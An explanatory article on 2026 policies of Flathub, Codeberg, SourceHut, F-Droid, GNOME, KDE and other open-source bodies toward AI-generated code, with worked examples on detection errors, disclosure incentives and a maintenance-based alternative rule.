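Flathub's May ban disallowed any AI-generated or AI-assisted code, documentation or other content, according to the text GamingOnLinux reprinted. In principle, a single code comment written by a chatbot could disqualify a program. The ban also covered patches, build scripts and extensions. Reviewers could reject an offending submission without reading further, and could permanently ban people who kept breaking the rules. Flathub allowed exceptions for "mature, well-maintained projects", but Linuxiac noted that it had set out no procedure for getting one.

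One developer soon asked about Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications on the engine of Google's Chrome browser. The developer argued that because Google uses language models heavily, every new Electron application must contain AI-generated code. Flathub's team replied in *How does the new Gen AI policy affect Electron apps?* that the ban applied to an application's own code and not to its dependencies. This makes sense if the aim was to save reviewers' time, since they don't read Electron's source, but less sense if it was to guard against copied code, which is no safer to distribute inside a dependency.

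Piotrowski announced the ban but supported it reluctantly. He wrote that he had kept the earlier wording milder because he had reservations. He considers language models inevitable and thinks they can be useful in open-source work. He had hoped to see more applications whose authors "made some effort beyond prompting an agent", but the behaviour of submitters wore him down. Holwerda welcomed the ban, but Piotrowski's reasons had little in common with Holwerda's view that AI-generated code is stolen and worthless.

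The October rule brought back case-by-case review but requires more disclosure. Linuxiac reports that developers may submit applications containing AI-generated material if they state which parts are AI-generated and roughly how much of the material there is. They need not disclose using AI for research, discussion or debugging if none of its output ends up in the application or its packaging. Reviewers can still refuse a program because AI played too large a part in it or they doubt its quality. OpenNET's *Flathub снял запрет на размещение приложений, разработанных с использованием AI-инструментов* (2026) adds that they may refuse it over doubts about future maintenance.

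Flathub kept two of its restrictions even for developers who disclose AI use. The manifest must contain no AI-generated or AI-assisted content, and developers may not use AI to open a pull request, write its description or commit messages, or reply to reviewers. Linuxiac gives no reason for keeping these restrictions, but reviewers handle a manifest and a pull request in every submission.

The ban would have kept Unisic, a program written by its developer's coding agents, off Flathub unless Flathub granted an exception. Under the revised rules, the developer could declare that agents wrote nearly all of the code, write the manifest by hand and answer the reviewers personally, but the reviewers could still reject the program.

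### Why Flathub changed its mind, and the July count

Flathub does not seem to have explained the reversal publicly. Linuxiac and OpenNET give no reason for it, and as of 23 October, the only two posts on Flathub's blog in 2026 were about its build system and the closing of its forum. One plausible guess is that the milder rule was closer to what Piotrowski had wanted all along. Another is that a total ban was becoming impractical, since about three quarters of the newer GitHub projects in *Agentic Very Much!* showed traces of coding agents.

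The forum's closure will make the new rule harder to study. Piotrowski (2026), in *Flathub Discourse is now read-only*, wrote that the forum had never become popular and that people waited there for answers that never came. Developers who want help with a submission must now ask in a chat channel. The old threads where reviewers explained what they counted as slop are still readable, but new explanations in chat will be much harder to find later.

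There are also no figures on submissions since the reversal. The closest substitute is the number of new applications that reach the store. Flathub Updates recorded 42 in the 21 days before Linuxiac reported the change on 8 October, or two a day, and 15 in the seven days after it, about the same rate. A week is too short to show whether the change had an effect, because an application submitted on 9 October might still have been under review on the 15th. Listings also don't show how many submissions reviewers rejected.

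The reversal came three months after Paterakis's post, but it does not imply that he miscounted, and there is no report that Flathub disputed his figures. Reviewers may still refuse a program if they expect its author to abandon it, which is the risk his count drew attention to.

It is more awkward for Sneddon, who had argued from the count that the ban was right. The 88 abandoned projects supported a strict standard, but a total ban also shuts out projects like the 32 that survived. Reviewers with discretion could in theory admit those and refuse the rest. In practice, they would have to predict which developers will stay, and the count doesn't measure how well they can do that. The ban may also have been right as an emergency measure for exhausted volunteers but wrong as a permanent rule.

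### Codeberg and SourceHut

Codeberg belongs to a German association whose members decide its rules. Of the 516 members who voted on excluding mostly AI-generated projects, 358 were in favour, 144 were against and 14 abstained. Supporters cast 71% of the votes for or against and 69% of all votes. Codeberg's *protecting our floss commons from llms* puts turnout at around half of the active members, so supporters made up roughly 35% of the active membership.

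Holwerda called the result a "complete ban", but the new clause covers only projects that "mostly consist of" code from generative AI tools. A reader pointed this out in a comment under his post and quoted the clause, which cites unclear copyright and a lack of safeguards against harmful code. Codeberg's announcement focused more on cost. A type of drive it had bought for €700 some years ago now cost €3,700 and was often out of stock. Some projects with one developer and virtually no users consumed at least as much storage and automated testing as the site's largest community projects. Codeberg called these "large ghost projects" and did not think donors should pay for them.

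In *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code*, Sneddon (2026) contrasts this with Flathub, where the burden fell on volunteers. The difference matters for the choice of rule because a host pays for a project as long as it stays online, even if nobody on its staff looks at the code.

Codeberg promised not to delete projects en masse and said it would not put much effort into automatic scanning. Its informal guidelines are considerably milder than the clause. Projects with an active community or a substantial history from before language models are unlikely to be affected. Codeberg discourages small experiments and personal scripts but will probably tolerate them. Projects may have to leave if agents develop them autonomously, if people write and maintain them with heavy AI use, or if they use far more resources than the people involved could have used working by hand.

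In *Codeberg Divides*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) objected that he could no longer say what percentage of his recent projects he had written himself. He thought "mostly" would be hard to enforce and expected moderate developers to leave. He wrote that Codeberg should say so if it wanted no AI at all, and that if it objected to spam and heavy resource use, it should write rules about those. The informal guidelines partly address resource use, because a tiny AI-generated project is probably safe and an enormous one is not. But the clause itself has no exemption for small projects, so developers have to trust the moderators to follow the guidelines.

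Little is known about enforcement since July, and Codeberg does not seem to have published a count of removals. One known effect is that the web browser project Helium withdrew its repositories from Codeberg, as Sudhanshu K (2026) reported in August in *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto*. Codeberg had also banned cryptocurrency projects. Helium's repositories there were only mirrors, so the departure made little difference to either side.

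In August, SourceHut, a smaller code host, went further and prohibited original content written with the help of language models, along with software that has generative AI features (SourceHut, 2026). The staff decided this after a discussion with users, and the rule took effect for new projects on 10 September. Developers may still use a model privately to review their work or look for security faults, as long as they write the code themselves. SourceHut also allows copies of large outside projects such as Linux, whose own rules are laxer.

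SourceHut complains that vibe-coded projects waste computing time and are "often" abandoned afterwards, but gives no figures. It says that its reasons are more political and ethical than practical, and that the biggest is the climate. It also concedes that language models find real bugs and that many programmers report good results with them. A lower abandonment rate would therefore be unlikely to change its position.

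SourceHut and Codeberg could settle part of the argument about abandonment, because they can see when each project on their servers began and last changed, including projects never submitted to a store. A count from either host would avoid the selection problem in the Flathub figures.

### LinuxLinks, F-Droid and Libreboot

A review site has more freedom than a store or a host because nobody expects it to cover everything. The LinuxLinks policy of 30 September treats coverage as a recommendation. Emms lists what the site may check in an AI-heavy project, including whether the advertised features exist and whether the maintainer can find and fix faults. He does not accept a large codebase or many commits as proof of quality, which is sensible because an agent can produce both in a weekend.

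Emms also treats old and new projects differently. LinuxLinks may continue to recommend a program with a long history and many users even if AI now does much of the work on it. It may wait to recommend a new program until the developer has a credible record of maintaining it. It may remove an entry if the project is later abandoned.

F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, has the most permissive text of the group. Its *Interim Policy on Use of Generative AI* neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools and holds all contributions to the same standards. Contributors must understand, review and test what they submit, and anyone planning a large automated change that affects many packages should discuss it with the project first. The text is worded as a proposal, meant to keep work from stalling while F-Droid develops its own policy, and it is unclear whether F-Droid has formally adopted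 it.

Most of the wording comes from Debian, one of the oldest Linux systems. Debian's developers had voted on several options and rejected an outright ban (Pogorelec, 2026, *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*). Debian can reasonably hold each of its package maintainers responsible for their own work because they are an established group. F-Droid would extend the same trust to people it may never have dealt with.

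Like Flathub, Libreboot retreated from a ban on AI-generated code. The project, which makes a free replacement for the firmware that starts a computer, dropped its total ban in November. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that the project now tries to keep such code to a minimum and allows exceptions when necessary. COSMIC instead tightened its rules and now requires contributors to confirm that their pull requests contain no AI-generated code, comments or descriptions, according to Linuxiac's *COSMIC Stops Accepting LLM-Generated Content in Pull Requests* (2026).

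### The KDE and GNOME debates

KDE and GNOME, which make the two main Linux desktops, both tried to agree on a rule in the autumn, but neither is known to have adopted one.

The dispute at KDE began with a conference talk in September that proposed an "AI-native KDE". According to Slashdot's *KDE and GNOME Developers Ponder How to Handle AI-Generated Contributions* (2026), the developer Nate Graham then opened a discussion about restricting AI-assisted contributions, and it quickly became heated. Mills (2026), in *KDE AI Policy Thread Locked After Outsiders Banned*, reports that Graham's draft would have required contributors to understand AI-generated code fully and to make it indistinguishable from human-written code. On 23 September, moderators banned two outsiders for derailing the discussion, then locked and deleted it. Graham said that almost none of the signatures on a petition for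 a complete ban came from KDE contributors.

On the same day, the GNOME developer Petridis (2026), in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, proposed banning the use of language models to create or change anything submitted to GNOME or hosted on its servers. He admitted that GNOME could not enforce this, but he thought the point of such a policy was to establish social norms. He also thought young volunteers would not want to spend their free time reviewing chatbot output for the benefit of corporations.

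On 19 November, Emmanuele Bassi, a long-standing GNOME developer, formally proposed a default policy on language models for GNOME projects that did not yet have one (Bassi, 2026, *Exit Music for a Film*). Contributors could use the models privately but not for anything they published, and any project could replace the default with its own rule. Bassi called the proposal harm reduction after a year of worthless bug reports and circular arguments in chat rooms.

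Bassi had expected objections from people who use AI tools, but a comment from Allan Day, the interim executive director of the GNOME Foundation, upset him more. Day wanted the proposal to address its effect on corporate support and asked for GNOME's partners to be consulted. Bassi saw this as an attempt to bring corporate interests into a decision that belonged to the community, and wondered whether Day's employer, Red Hat, had told him to do it. Bassi retracted the proposal and stepped back from GNOME.

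In *On the AI RFC*, Day (2026) replied on 7 December that the suggestion about Red Hat was "entirely false". He said he had been giving his personal opinion and apologised for not making that clear. He wrote that the Foundation has no position on AI and that its board has not tried to reach one. He was sad that several volunteers had left, which was the opposite of what he had wanted.

Bassi was the main or only developer of several GNOME components. *Эммануэль Басси покидает GNOME* (yorshka, 2026) reports that he asked others to take over libraries such as json-glib and gobject-introspection, and cited burnout and the flood of junk contributions. The dispute, which was partly about unmaintained software, has left some established, widely used code in need of a maintainer.

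Individual GNOME projects can still ban AI-generated content, but in July Alan Coopersmith told the oss-security mailing list that GNOME's security team would no longer forward vulnerability reports to projects that do. If Kroah-Hartman is right that AI-written reports have become good, these projects could miss real faults. Bassi might not mind losing the reports, since he found AI-written ones even worse than the other junk reports.

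### Whether reviewers can tell who wrote the code

Most of these rules require someone to work out how a program was written, which almost nobody claims they can do reliably. LinuxLinks sets no percentage for this reason, and SourceHut will not use detection tools. Codeberg says some people are wrongly accused over work they did themselves, while others escape detection by telling their models to avoid telltale patterns.

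Even a fairly accurate reviewer would make many false accusations if few submissions were AI-generated. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer recognises 90% of AI-generated programs and wrongly flags 10% of handwritten ones. If half of 100 submissions are AI-generated, the reviewer flags 45 correctly and 5 wrongly, so one in ten accusations is false. If only 20 are AI-generated, the reviewer flags 18 correctly and 8 wrongly, so nearly a third are false. Nobody seems to have measured the real error rates at Flathub.

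A rule about "mostly" AI-generated code adds a second difficulty, because the answer depends on what one counts. For example, an agent might write 6,000 lines of a program in 10 commits, while the developer writes another 4,000 lines in 90 commits and rewrites 1,500 of the agent's lines along the way. The agent would have written 60% of the original lines and 45% of the lines that remain, but made only 10% of the commits, so the developer could honestly answer either "yes" or "no" to Codeberg's question.

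Reviewers can more easily check whether contributors understand their code than who typed it. Petridis would expect contributors to explain their changes and show that they know the problem they are working on, though they could get written answers from a chatbot. Graham's draft also required understanding, but its demand for code that looks human-written could encourage people to remove the traces of AI use that reviewers now rely on.

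### Whether disclosure rewards honesty

Asking developers to declare their AI use avoids some of the guesswork, but only if they have a reason to tell the truth.

| Body | Is disclosure required? | Developer discloses heavy AI use | Developer hides it and is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flathub, since October | Yes, with the affected parts and rough extent | Reviewers decide | Possible rejection, and a permanent ban for repeated violations |
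| LinuxLinks | Yes, with the tools used and how a person checked the output | Coverage is less likely | LinuxLinks normally declines the project |
| F-Droid's proposal | No, but encouraged | Same standards as for other work | No penalty for hiding it |
| SourceHut | AI-assisted work is banned | Project has to move elsewhere | SourceHut suspends the account |

Under a total ban, honest developers have no chance of acceptance, and dishonest ones have some. Disclosure improves matters only if reviewers regularly accept programs whose developers declare their AI use. As an illustration, suppose that Flathub accepts 60% of the programs that reviewers believe to be handwritten and 30% of those with declared AI use. Let *d* be the chance of catching somebody who hides it, and suppose that getting caught does as much harm to a developer as a listing does good. Hiding AI use then stops being worthwhile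 when

0.6 × (1 − *d*) − *d* = 0.3

which gives *d* ≈ 19%. Reviewers would have to catch about one liar in five. Under a total ban with the same penalty, the right-hand side is 0 and they would have to catch 38%. If they accepted only 5% of the declared programs, the figure would be 34%, and disclosure would be hardly better than a ban at encouraging honesty.

Flathub has not published acceptance rates, so developers can't tell which of these cases they are in. Some will be honest anyway, as the developers of Unisic and raspbeguy's program were before the rule required it. The disclosure rule also makes false accusations more serious. A reviewer who mistakes a handwritten program for AI-generated work now in effect accuses its developer of lying, whereas in May the mistake was only about which tool the developer had used.

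Honest disclosure of AI use may also fail to reduce the number of poor submissions. NLnet (2026) had allowed moderate AI use in grant proposals if applicants clearly documented it. Its strategy director, Michiel Leenaars, described the result as "an avalanche of additional proposals lacking maturity and relevance", which demoralised the experts who read them. After processing thousands of applications, NLnet banned AI for writing proposals, except where applicants need it for accessibility, and limited AI to "read-only" use in funded projects.

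This is the best available evidence about what might happen at Flathub, and it is discouraging. However, NLnet gives away money, which probably attracts more opportunists than a free app store listing does. Flathub has also kept its ban on automated pull requests, so submitters have to do at least some of the work by hand. Leenaars said NLnet was not making recommendations for anyone else.

### A maintenance rule that does not mention AI

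If the main concern is abandonment, a store could test for that directly, without considering AI use. Flathub's minimum age of one month is a mild version of this. A stricter version would hold each new submission for three months and review it only if its author is still active.

Such a rule would have screened out many of the projects in Paterakis's count, especially those that stopped right after submission. Suppose all 88 abandoned projects had stopped during the waiting period and checking each of the 120 took five minutes. The checks would take 10 hours, and full reviews of the remaining 32, at 3 hours each, would take 96. The total would be 106 hours, compared with 360 for reviewing everything and 30 for rejecting AI-generated programs on sight. Volunteers would therefore spend 76 more hours than under a ban, or about two and a half hours per remaining application, but they would not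 have to guess whether AI wrote the code.

The real saving would be smaller, because authors would adapt. If Flathub checks for recent commits, an author can have an agent make one every week. A better test is whether the author fixes reported faults, but an unlisted program may have few users to report them. Reviewers could instead send the author a question about the program after three months. That would also be fairer to the author of a finished tool, which may not need new commits.

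A waiting period would also delay handwritten applications. That is reasonable for users, since an abandoned password manager is equally dangerous whether a person or an AI wrote it. But it is harder on careful newcomers, and some good developers would probably not bother to submit their work.

Waiting does not help a code host, because the project takes up server space in the meantime. Codeberg could limit storage and automated testing for projects with few contributors, which is close to what Ronacher suggested. Flathub would still need its rule against chatbot replies, since even a devoted author can waste a reviewer's time. SourceHut would not accept a maintenance rule as a substitute, because its objections to AI apply equally to a program that somebody has maintained for ten years.
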